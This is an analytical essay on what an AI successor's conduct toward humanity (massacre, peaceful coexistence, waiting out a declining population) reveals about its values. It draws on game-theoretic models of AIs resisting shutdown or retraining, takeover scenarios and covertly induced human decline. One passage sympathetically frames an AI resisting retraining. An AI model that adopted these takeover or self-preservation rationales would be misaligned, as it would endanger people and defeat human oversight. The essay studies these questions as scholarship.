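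In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his side attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan could have ruined its plan by explaining it. An AI bargaining with its developers might be in a similar position. To prove it could escape their control, it might have to reveal the security hole it intended to use, which the developers would then close.

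The second answer is that the two sides can't trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger can be killed the first time he trusts the wrong person.

This problem gets worse when one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans and an AI are competing for something worth 1 unit a year, and both discount the future so that the whole stream is worth 10 units today. Humans have a 70% chance of winning a war now, but only 10% from next year. Attacking now is worth 7 units to them, minus the damage they would suffer in the war. If they wait, the AI can offer them all of this year's unit, but after that it has no reason to offer more than they could expect from fighting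 with a 10% chance of winning, which is worth at most 0.9 units today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 units, so humans do better by attacking unless the damage would exceed about 5 units.

The AI could prevent this war by promising to keep sharing after it became stronger, if humans had a reason to believe the promise. In Fearon's model, both sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and the stronger side would break its promise. A successor with restraint would keep it, but humans who couldn't verify this would have the same reason to attack, so even a trustworthy AI might end up in a war.

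His third answer is that some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. He finds this less convincing, because the sides can usually offer payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems. The two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war, but they would need to know the loser would accept the result. Shutting down an AI may look like another all-or-nothing issue, but developers could store the system and promise to run it again later, and the AI would then have to decide whether to believe them.

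*War Is in the Error Term* adds that these conditions are necessary for war but don't guarantee it, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. If conflict with AI is like this, two AIs with identical values could come to power in identical circumstances, one after a massacre and the other after a treaty. The more luck determines whether a successor kills, the less we can learn about its values from either outcome.

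### Humans who might switch the AI off

Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this reasoning to humans and AIs in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under current law, AI systems are property, and their owners can delete or retrain them at will. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its own goals if the company replaces it, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives governments a reason to help the company.

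In the model, each side can either attack, which means trying to permanently stop the other from pursuing its goals, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects. For humans, an attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. Both sides have reason to make their attacks decisive. For example, an AI that killed only the chief executive trying to shut it down would soon face everyone else.

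| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans face the same payoffs, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

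An AI with good goals could be in this position too. For example, a company might be about to retrain an AI because the AI keeps refusing to help design factory farms. Many people would think the AI's goals were better than the company's, but if the AI did nothing, it would still lose the ability to pursue them, just as a paperclip maximiser would.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that humans and AIs can gain from trade. If trade raised the value of peace above 5,000 for each side, neither would benefit from attacking a peaceful partner. Both might still attack, because neither would want to be peaceful while the other attacked. But an AI that would have fought humans under the old laws might trade with them for decades under the new ones without any change in its values.

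Circumstances can also make bad agents behave well. In the discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, one commenter argues that most conquerors got along with at least some people for practical reasons. Even Hitler protected his inner circle while pursuing genocide, and the commenter thinks this was probably because he needed their cooperation. Without that need, he might have killed nearly everyone.

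In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack includes anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals, so an AI could attack by taking control of the world's weapons and computers without killing everyone. The game gives the AI a reason to disempower humans, but it would need a further reason to exterminate them, such as having no safer way to win.

The payoffs also leave out any concern for the other side. Suppose the AI values gains to humans, but less than its own. With the numbers in the table, it would prefer to leave peaceful humans alone only if it valued each unit for them at more than two-thirds of a unit for itself. An AI could therefore care about humans quite a lot and still attack them, but the more it cared, the harder it would try to win without killing them.

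### After humans stop being a threat

Salib and Goldstein intend their model for AIs with roughly human-level abilities, give or take a wide margin. An arbitrarily powerful AI could attack with little damage to itself and almost no risk of losing, so the harm it would suffer in a war would no longer give it a reason to keep the peace. But it would also have little to fear from humans, so it couldn't claim that it had to kill them before they shut it down. If it killed them anyway, we would have to look for another motive, such as wanting their resources or not caring whether they lived.

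This makes killing much weaker evidence of bad values. In the earlier invented example, bad successors killed humanity 50% of the time and good ones 5%, a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1. Suppose utilitarian reasoning and dangerous circumstances raise the figure for good successors to 30%. The ratio falls to 0.50 / 0.30, or about 1.7 to 1. If good and bad successors were equally likely beforehand, a killing now makes the probability of bad values about 63%, compared with 91% before. Peace also becomes weaker evidence of good values. It favours them by only 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4 to 1, which makes their probability about 58%.

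However, these figures combine successors that faced a serious threat with those that didn't. Suppose half of each kind faced one. Under threat, good successors kill 55% of the time and bad ones 70%. Without a threat, the figures are 5% and 30%. The averages are still 30% and 50%, but the two situations are very different:

| | Good successors that kill | Bad successors that kill | Likelihood ratio | Probability of bad values after a killing |
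|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious threat** | 55% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% |
| **No serious threat** | 5% | 30% | 6 | 86% |
| **Threat unknown** | 30% | 50% | 1.7 | 63% |

If we know only that humans are gone, we have to use the bottom row, but if we also know that they were already helpless when the successor killed them, we can use the middle row, where killing is again strong evidence of bad values. An AI might still fear that helpless people would one day build a rival, but it could prevent that by controlling the computers they would need. Only the utilitarian explanation for a good successor killing everyone still applies fully after the successor has won, because a utilitarian that wanted to turn human atoms into happier minds would want them just as much when humans were harmless.

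## The case that waiting for a peaceful decline points to humane values

If killing people who are already helpless is strong evidence of bad values, then sparing them should count in a successor's favour. Suppose a successor controls every weapon, factory and data centre on Earth while the human population is shrinking because people have few children. It could kill the remaining humans in an afternoon, but it waits, perhaps for centuries, until the last of them dies of old age.

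An AI that waits for humanity to decline peacefully seems to respect what people want. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, and the AI lets them, though nobody could stop it from doing otherwise. We would expect this of an agent that is nice in Carlsmith's sense.

A successor that waits also appears to keep its agreements. The last few thousand humans would presumably still own land and have contracts with AI companies, but each year they would be less able to enforce their rights. In Fearon's model, the stronger side breaks its promises once it has nothing to fear. A successor that kept honouring the property deeds of a dozen ninety-year-olds would behave much better than the model predicts. It would also be putting off whatever else it wanted to do with their land, though this is less impressive if the delay barely sets it back.

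A long wait seems to be better evidence than a short one, because it gives the successor more chances to change its mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successor with bad values has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, and one with good values has a 0.1% chance. One peaceful year would hardly distinguish them, but after a hundred, 90% of the good successors would still be waiting, compared with 13% of the bad ones. That is a likelihood ratio of nearly 7 to 1 in favour of good values.

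### Barnett's two kinds of disempowerment

Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* rests on a distinction between violent and peaceful human disempowerment. In the violent kind, AIs take power by force. In the peaceful kind, humans willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes, for instance by giving AIs rights and then hiring them to run more and more of the world. He thinks the violent kind is morally bad and the peaceful kind is probably good, or at least neutral.

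Barnett did not always put it this way. In 2023 he described his best guess at how AI could go wrong. In that scenario, AIs take over nearly all work within about a decade, and humans retire with only nominal power. AI values then drift until the AIs decide to stop listening to humans. He said this would be very bad, even though it involved near-perfect alignment and no deception. He later wrote that he still largely agreed with the scenario but had been unclear about "disempowerment", and that his moral objection was mainly to AIs seizing power suddenly by unlawful or violent means. He also suspects that the transition to AI will be fairly peaceful.

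His favourite comparison is with the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution. The economy was growing, so individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained a great deal. He argues that if AIs have interests that matter morally, their rise could be good in the same way.

This is chiefly a moral judgment about how power should change hands. It doesn't depend on what AIs would do with the power, so someone could accept it and still expect them to waste every galaxy they reach. Barnett writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would human children who don't share his exact values. He vehemently disagrees with the values of many humans and still respects their autonomy.

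We would have to add two premises to get from Barnett's distinction to a prediction about the future. The successor must have kept the peace because it has restraint, and successors with restraint must be more likely to have good ends. Barnett expects good ends because AIs learn from human writing, but violent AIs would learn from the same writing. That reason makes good values more likely before we see any conduct, but it doesn't show that peaceful conduct makes them more likely still.

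Lawful conduct isn't always restrained, either. One commenter asked Barnett about a future in which AIs break no laws but buy up farmland for uses other than farming, so that over months or years many people can no longer provide for themselves. This, the commenter suggested, might be an indirect form of violence. Another worried that AIs could outcompete humans "fair and square" and end up owning the rights to all the water.

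Barnett replied that it would be bad if AIs left a large fraction of humans destitute and dying, just as it would be if humans did. But he thinks automation will create so much wealth that providing for everyone will be easy. People could live on dividends, interest, welfare, charity, help from relatives, or jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human.

Whether he is right depends on prices as well as incomes. Suppose human incomes grow by 5% a year while AI demand pushes up the price of farmland by 20% a year. A family that spends 10% of its income on the land that feeds it would spend 38% after ten years and more than its whole income within eighteen, even though its income would have more than doubled by then. Barnett's aristocrats could lose relative power and stay comfortable because nobody was outbidding them for food. Governments could prevent this by taxing AIs or reserving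 land, but the AIs might have a lot of influence over governments.

A successor that bought the farmland knowing people would starve would be killing them as a side effect of its business. If it could see them starving and kept buying, we should draw much the same conclusion about its values as if it had boiled the oceans.

### The law-abiding paperclip makers

But suppose the successor is as scrupulous as the law-abiding paperclip makers in Carlsmith's thought experiment. He imagines a sect that appeared in the 1960s, in a society otherwise like ours, and has grown ever since. Passers-by can see neat stacks of paperclip boxes in members' gardens and garages, and the richer members own warehouses.

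At this stage, it is hard to see what anyone could complain about. A liberal society leaves people alone when they spend their evenings collecting stamps, listening to noise music or watching bad television, and Carlsmith thinks it should treat the paperclip makers the same way.

Their work makes everyone around them richer and healthier, and all their deals are consensual, fully informed and good for both sides. But their productivity also brings them power. Their population grows unusually fast, they own a growing share of the capital, and they gain political influence more honestly than most of their rivals. Analysts predict that within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined, just as technology is about to settle who shapes the long-run future.

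Carlsmith stipulates that the AI successors never turn nasty once they are in charge, since we might suspect they would. They don't hurt anyone or hide any suffering or slavery in the paperclip piles, but they still turn most of the galaxies into paperclips.

Carlsmith distinguishes this loss from a massacre partly because the distant galaxies don't belong to us. Losing them to the paperclip makers would be more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded.

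Suppose that the other humans gradually stop having children. The paperclip makers wouldn't speed up the decline. They would respect their neighbours' wills, tend their graves, and make paperclips from whatever nobody had inherited. An observer who saw only the last century of human life would find genuine respect, honesty and self-control, even though the paperclip makers' goal was worthless.

The story shows that this combination is possible, but not that it is common. Carlsmith insists that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will be like this, and he has to stipulate a good deal to make them so. Still, the possibility is a problem for anyone who equates decent behaviour with good values. Waiting is evidence of a good future only if successors like the paperclip makers are less common than the wise and kindly ones we would hope for.

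Because AI successors with genuine restraint won't enslave anyone or build suffering into their factories, their universe avoids the worst outcomes that Sotala and Gloor describe. Their restraint is therefore better evidence that the future won't be full of misery than that it will contain much of value.

Even that protection is limited if it consists only of respect for law and property. Carlsmith mentions a libertarian world in which every sentient being eventually dies, loses its property or is outcompeted, all by legal means. That world would contain no cruelty because no sentient beings would be left. He concludes that for love, joy and beauty to survive, agents who care about them need enough power to preserve them.

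### Sparing humans without caring about them

The paperclip makers at least have real restraint, but a successor could also spare humans out of self-interest. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc for its paperclips. Humans own the zinc, so the AI can either buy it or steal it.

Suppose the AI gains 10 by stealing without punishment and 6 by buying, but loses 5 if humans punish the theft. If humans would rather spend resources punishing theft than accept the loss, the AI will buy, and it will look like an honest customer to observers.

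Thompson then considers cases where humans are weaker. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes less from them to keep them from leaving. If they are trapped, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing, as a sensible autocrat would. If the AI has no long-term interest in them, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. This gives it a reason to pay in advance for goods it can't steal because they don't exist yet. Humans do worse in each successive case, but Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires both a short-sighted AI and humans who can neither punish it nor leave.

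This assumes that humans make something the AI wants. They may not once a successor can run the whole economy with machines. In that case, robots would supply materials such as zinc, and the AI would lose its reason for treating humans decently.

A concern for reputation could last longer. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a post about artificial superintelligence, starts from the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, in which civilisations that expand quickly through space are rare and young enough that their light hasn't reached us yet. An AI that took this model seriously would expect to meet powerful aliens one day. If they learned that it had exterminated its makers, they might treat it as a threat or refuse to trade with it. Keeping humans alive would guard against this and use few of the AI's resources.

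Chakrabarti's (2025) open letter to future AIs makes a similar appeal and adds several others. Humans might be useful in some way the AI hasn't thought of, and bringing them back would probably take more resources than keeping them. The AI might be in a simulation designed to test it. It will also build agents and send them to distant stars, where the speed of light will limit its control over them and their goals may change. If it spares its creators, it may help establish a norm that protects it from its creations.

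Some people want to strengthen these incentives. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* suggests sending aliens a message that asks them to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well, and promises that humans will do the same for AIs that aliens create. *Message to Any Future AI* advises an AI to behave as though an invisible peer were always watching.

The aliens would face the same inference problem we do. If an AI can gain a good reputation using few of its resources, they learn very little from its kindness. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* accepts this and compares such an AI to a philanthropist who gives away a tiny fraction of a fortune to look generous. Treating humans much more lavishly would be a better signal. Even then, distant observers might struggle to tell whether humans were flourishing or had been altered to look happy, and an AI that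 could fake the evidence might not need to keep anyone alive.

An outside party could also reward an AI for keeping humans alive. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI might store human brain states and sell them to aliens, though he doubts many of the more exotic arguments for mercy. Christiano suggests that the reward could come from humans who keep control in some other branch of reality. They could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken control, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that has really taken control can't be sure it isn't one of the simulations, so it also has a reason to be kind.

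*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* presents this as a deal in which the rewards are planets. If a simulated paperclip maximiser spares its Earth, the humans let it turn real planets into paperclips, giving up better uses for those planets. This is a form of acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other will do. If it works, it shows that somebody, somewhere, is willing to give up resources to save human lives, but the AI itself might not care about humans at all.

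Finally, a successor might have no interest in Earth, but it would have to be uninterested in many other things too. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that an AI could kill humans without touching them, because Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect energy. Greenblatt allows in the Redwood Research notes that some AIs might not want rapid industrial expansion, perhaps because they don't care about it or intrinsically dislike change. He adds that if there were several AIs and even one wanted to expand quickly, expansion would happen unless the others coordinated or fought to stop it.

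An AI that left humans alone because it wanted very little would probably build very little. Its future might contain no horrors, but the galaxies would stay much as they are now. This is another way a peaceful AI could leave a future with almost nothing of value in it.

Lasting reasons like these limit how much a long wait can show. In the earlier example, only 13% of bad successors were still waiting after a hundred years. Suppose that half of all bad successors have some permanent reason to spare humans, and that the other half have a 2% chance of killing them each year. After a century, 57% of bad successors would still be waiting, and the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6 to 1 instead of nearly 7 to 1. The ratio could never exceed 2 to 1, however long the peace lasted.

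But most of these motives would give a successor reason to prevent humans from dying out. An AI would encourage people to have children if it wanted their labour, was paid for each living human, or hoped to show its thriving creators to visiting aliens. If a successor could easily have reversed the decline but respectfully let it continue, these motives become less likely explanations, while respect for people's choices and lack of interest become more likely. The reputation motive remains possible, since a clean record might be enough for the aliens.

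### Arranged declines and unplanned ones

This argument assumes that the successor is only waiting. It might instead be causing the decline, and it would have a strong reason to if it wanted humans gone but had some reason not to kill them.

If women have an average of one child each, every generation is about half the size of the one before. A population of eight billion would take roughly 33 generations to disappear, or about a thousand years at thirty years per generation. At half a child each, the wait falls to about 500 years, and at a tenth of a child, to about 230. A successor could shorten the wait by centuries without hurting anyone, by making children a little less appealing each year.

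Agreeable AI companions, films in which parents are miserable and a shortage of affordable family homes would all help reduce births, and people would experience each as their own preference or as bad luck. Even an investigator with full access to the records might find it hard to tell a deliberate plan to do this from a business that sold people what they liked.

A peaceful human decline may not be part of any plan. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seeking power or betraying anyone. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they depended on human participation. As AIs become better workers, advisers, artists and companions, that dependence disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example,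 has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented.

People who saw this coming might still be unable to stop it. Companies that kept human staff would lose business to those that didn't, and the winners could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement. The same companies would put pressure on governments that tried to protect human workers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this. They think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources.

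*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while economies still needed human workers, institutions would have some reason to look after those workers.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, though, human replacement might not reflect anyone's values. Every AI involved could be honest and helpful to its own customers, and nobody would have decided that there should be no more humans. The decline would be nearly useless as evidence about the AIs' ultimate goals. We could learn more from what the AIs did once they could see what was happening and intervene.

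Low birth rates could lead to human extinction without AI. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) uses population estimates for 2020 and 2025 to measure how fast the number of children under five is falling relative to the number of adults aged 15 to 44. If that trend continues, the last human will die by 2394. This extrapolates almost 370 years from five years of data. It also leaves out a source of recovery, since any small group that kept having large families would eventually make up most of the population.

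A complete decline is suspicious because, for humans to disappear without any pressure, every religious community, remote village and family would have to stop replacing itself. That could happen, but it would be far more likely if the successor helped it along. An observer who knows only that no humans are left and that nobody killed them should therefore think it quite likely that the successor induced the decline.

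### Telling one kind of waiting from another

Waiting is evidence of a successor's values only if the successor could have done something else. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett expects the first AI agents with goals of their own to be too weak to take over the world, and to live under humans who can modify them or shut them down. They would probably look for peaceful ways to gain autonomy whatever their values were, so good behaviour at that stage is weak evidence of how they would treat humans who could not stop them. It is stronger evidence once they can kill without risk, and stronger still if they know that no alien, rival or simulator is watching. Even then, an AI might keep pretending to be humane long after it had won, or change its values after the last human died.

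An investigator could then test whether the successor caused the decline by comparing people who lived with AI and people who didn't. If communities that avoided AI companions kept their numbers up while neighbouring communities shrank, the companions were probably responsible. This wouldn't prove that the successor intended the decline, but if it also saw the comparison and didn't change its behaviour, we could at least say that it didn't mind the decline.

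Honesty is easier to check, because people can compare what the successor told them with its own records. A successor that knew its companions were reducing births could have said so, published its population forecasts, and explained what would reverse the decline. If people then chose to have no children, the decline would meet Greenblatt's condition of an informed choice. If the successor hid the forecasts or told worried couples not to worry, its gentleness in other respects looks more like a method of replacing people.

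The most revealing evidence may be how the successor treated people who wanted children or longer lives. Each birth and each extra decade of life makes the wait longer, so a successor that merely wants humans out of the way has a reason not to help. One that cares about people's wishes has a reason to offer fertility treatment, childcare, money and medicine, even though humans might then never die out. Refusing a request for help is a worse sign than not offering it, because a considerate successor might hesitate to push children on people who seem content without them. A system like the one Metzinger describes might refuse to help people have children because it sincerely believes that it is kinder not to bring anyone into existence. That refusal would be clearer evidence of its goals than any length of waiting.

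## What sparing humans would cost a successor

How much we can learn from a successor's mercy depends on what it gave up to be merciful. Humans who live out their lives take up land, sunlight and time that the successor could have used for its own projects. Its weight on humans is the largest share of everything it hopes to gain that it would give up to let them do so. It spares them when

weight on humans > cost of sparing them

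where the cost is a share of the same total. If we know the cost and see the successor spare humans, we can conclude that its weight on them is higher than the cost. If it kills them, its weight is lower. We can't conclude anything finer. A successor that would have given up half the universe for humans behaves exactly like one that would have killed them if the price had doubled.

The weight also includes anything the successor expects to gain by keeping humans alive, such as a good reputation among aliens, so even a high weight may not come from kindness.

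### The price of a short delay

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt argues that the main drawback for an AI of keeping humans alive would be a short delay. He thinks it would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could grow at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved everyone into them, and then resume growing. During the delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach, but he estimates the loss at well below one billionth of the resources AIs will eventually have.

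How much an AI successor would give up to spare humans depends on what counts as sparing them. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth of its resources. Leaving the oceans and the biosphere intact would be a larger sacrifice than building shelters, because the AI would have to do more of its early growth in space. In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that this would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. Giving humans a whole star a few decades later would be almost no sacrifice by comparison.

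Suppose sparing humans takes up one billionth of the resources a successor could reach. A successor that spares them has then shown only that the weight it gives them is above one billionth. With about twenty billion galaxies in reach, it would give up twenty of them to keep eight billion people alive, but it might refuse to give up twenty-one.

Sparing humans would take so little that Greenblatt thinks most AIs would have some reason to do it. He guesses that an AI that takes over has an 85% chance of having at least a small motive to keep humans alive, because it cares about them or because someone else would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that small motives fail to save them, and a 30% chance that the AI has a much larger motive, one with a weight above one thousandth. His 25% estimate for extinction also allows for deaths during the takeover and for AIs that want humans dead. In the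 other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average he expects a takeover to kill around half of humanity.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

Even if sparing humans would take very little of a successor's resources, it won't spare them unless it wants to. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, it would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the solar energy it could collect. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can afford it. There are far more than three billion possible uses for $77, and he would run out of money before funding three billion of them.

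Christiano agrees that the AI would have to care, but thinks it could easily care enough. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. He says most human societies would spend far more than that on goals such as treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and thinks it could obviously have preferences about the civilisation that created it. He could understand someone putting the chance that it cares a little at 50%, but not at 10%.

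Soares replies that an AI may well care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. Similarly, people who set out to preserve a wilderness might also want to end its animals' suffering, and could change the place a great deal by doing so. He thinks it is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem to make an AI care about actual humans and keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its values.

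They disagree mainly about how natural it is to respect the wishes of whoever already exists. Greenblatt, who sides with Christiano, asks what humans would do if they found aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet and not become computer hardware. He doubts that humans would do anything as bad as killing them. One commenter replied with a planet of conscious paperclip makers who plan to turn themselves and their children into paperclips, and predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. But those humans would be trying to save the children, so the example shows that kind agents can override others' wishes, not that they would kill others for their atoms.

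Another commenter on the Redwood Research notes accepts the reasoning about costs but gives AIs no more than a 10 to 15% chance of caring "even a little bit". Preferences the AI picks up in training and deals with humans in other branches of reality each contribute only about 1 percentage point, and most of the rest comes from possible trade with aliens. The commenter argues that if training had gone well enough to make an AI care about humans in the right way, the AI wouldn't have taken over. This is a good reason for pessimism about AIs that seize power, but it applies much less to a successor that humans willingly put in charge.

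The meaning of "slight" caring is also in dispute. In the Redwood Research comments, one reader points out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. An AI might similarly prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still choose an extra galaxy over keeping humans. Greenblatt answers that by slight caring he means being willing to give up the resources that sparing humans requires, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare the people using that matter. A successor that thinks in absolute amounts will weigh the one-billionth share as twenty galaxies rather than as a tiny fraction.

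After further thought, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide a sufficient motive, provided that the AIs cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If we ignore those conditions, treat the two motives as independent (he accepts that they are correlated), and keep his earlier 20% chance that small motives fail, humans would have a 67% chance of surviving the industrial expansion. Seeing them survive would raise the probability that the AI intrinsically cares from 35% to 42%, and seeing them die would lower it to 21%.

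With the pessimistic commenter's figures, humans' survival would raise that probability from 1% to roughly 10%, and their death would hardly change it. People who already expect AIs to be indifferent would therefore learn more if an AI spared humans than if it killed them.

### Before and after victory

An AI that has not yet won may have to give up much more to spare humans. Suppose killing everyone would make its victory almost certain, while sparing them would cut its chance of winning to 99%. By sparing them, it would lose 1% of everything it hopes to gain, which is ten million times more than one billionth. If it kills everyone, we learn only that its weight on humans is below about 1%. An AI with a weight of half a percent would give up a hundred million galaxies to save humanity, but it would still kill everyone to make its victory almost certain.

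To see how much difference this makes, suppose that half of all successors with good values have a weight above 1%, 48% have one between a billionth and 1%, and 2% have one below a billionth. For successors with bad values, let the figures be 5%, 45% and 50%. These numbers are invented, but they give a likelihood ratio for each combination of conduct and timing:

| | Before victory, when sparing humans costs 1% | After victory, when sparing humans costs one billionth |
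|---|---|---|
| **Kills humans** | Weight below 1%; favours bad values by 1.9 to 1 | Weight below one billionth; favours bad values by 25 to 1 |
| **Spares humans** | Weight above 1%; favours good values by 10 to 1 | Weight above one billionth; favours good values by 2 to 1 |

Killing people who are helpless after the successor has won is strong evidence that it is bad, because hardly any good successor cares so little about them. Hardly any bad successor cares enough about people to spare them while they might still win, so sparing them then is strong evidence that the successor is good. A successor that kills most of humanity to gain power and then looks after the survivors must give humans a weight between a billionth and 1%. In this example, such weights are about equally common among good and bad successors, so this conduct is almost no evidence either way.

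The top right cell depends on a victorious AI needing few resources to spare humans. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that taking humans apart would be easier than watching them forever to stop them from building a rival. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that a successor could easily assign several superintelligent police officers to every human. If they are right, fear of a rival is a weak justification for killing people once the AI has won.

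The bottom left cell has a different weakness, because sparing people can help an AI win. Greenblatt writes in the Redwood Research notes that an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. He also thinks that in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs gradually take control, early mass killing would only have provoked a stronger response. Human coups often kill few people, and he expects some of the reasons to apply to AIs.

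Several readers in the Redwood Research comments disagree. Coup leaders need people to govern and foreign customers who will still trade with them, while an AI might need neither. An AI only slightly cleverer than humanity would also face threats from missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, and an engineered virus could remove them all at once.

An observer therefore has to know whether sparing humans lowered the AI's chance of victory. If it raised that chance, even an AI that placed no value on humans would have spared them. And if an AI kills everyone when sparing them would have raised its chance of victory by a percentage point, it has either made a mistake or wants humans dead badly enough to accept worse odds.

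### The price of a seven-hundred-year wait

A peaceful decline takes far longer than moving people into shelters. With one child per woman, a population of eight billion falls below 1,000 after 23 generations:

8,000,000,000 / 2²³ ≈ 954

At thirty years per generation, this takes roughly 700 years. That is too slow to count as extinction in Greenblatt's estimates, which cover only the first 300 years after a takeover.

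*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* predicts a much faster end. The essay's guess is that even if superintelligence turns out somewhat nice, most biological humans die or die out within about 10 to 80 years, though this includes people uploaded without clear consent. With one child per woman, there would still be more than a billion people after 80 years, so small families alone couldn't explain humanity nearly vanishing by then.

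The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, provides the figures we need to price the longer wait. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so there are galaxies that a ship leaving today could reach but one leaving next year could not. About 3 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies slip away each year, and the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion. If the successor stopped all expansion for 700 years, it would lose

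700 / 5,000,000,000 = 0.00000014

or about one part in 7 million. That is two or three thousand galaxies, and 140 times the billionth in the earlier example. A successor with a weight of exactly one billionth could afford to wait only five years.

But the successor wouldn't have to stop, because it could leave Earth alone and launch its ships from elsewhere in the Solar System. It would lose a year or so at the start, and after that only Earth's materials and the sunlight that falls on the planet. This sunlight is less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. The 700 years therefore add practically nothing to what the successor loses.

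| What the successor does | Approximate cost, as a share of everything it could reach |
|---|---|
| Keeps humans only as uploads | 1 in a trillion |
| Pauses for a month to put humans in shelters | 1 in 60 billion |
| Leaves Earth intact, with a delay of one to three years | 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Halts all expansion for 700 years | 1 in 7 million |
| Accepts a 1% lower chance of victory | 1 in 100 |

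A successor that settles the galaxies while it waits seven centuries for humans to die out gives up hardly more than one that waits ten years, though the longer peace gives it more chances to change its mind.

Even a complete halt might not be a sacrifice. Ord points out that waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes a civilisation's spacecraft one part in 5 billion faster, or improves what it does in each galaxy by the same fraction. A careful successor might spend 700 years on better plans even if there were no humans on Earth.

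An induced decline also looks worse because sparing humans would require so little of the successor. If it can already expand everywhere else, it gains almost nothing by making humans die out sooner. A successor that still works to discourage births must give people's wish for children very little weight, or want humanity to end.

### When mercy is expensive

All these estimates assume that the successor values a galaxy the same no matter when it gets there. Suppose instead that it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay would then reduce the value of what it gets by about 0.08%, which is more than 800,000 times one billionth, and a 700-year halt would reduce it by more than 99.9%. If this successor killed everyone to save a month, we could conclude only that its weight on humans was below 0.08%. Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research notes that most kinds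 of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from power that takes years to win, and more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

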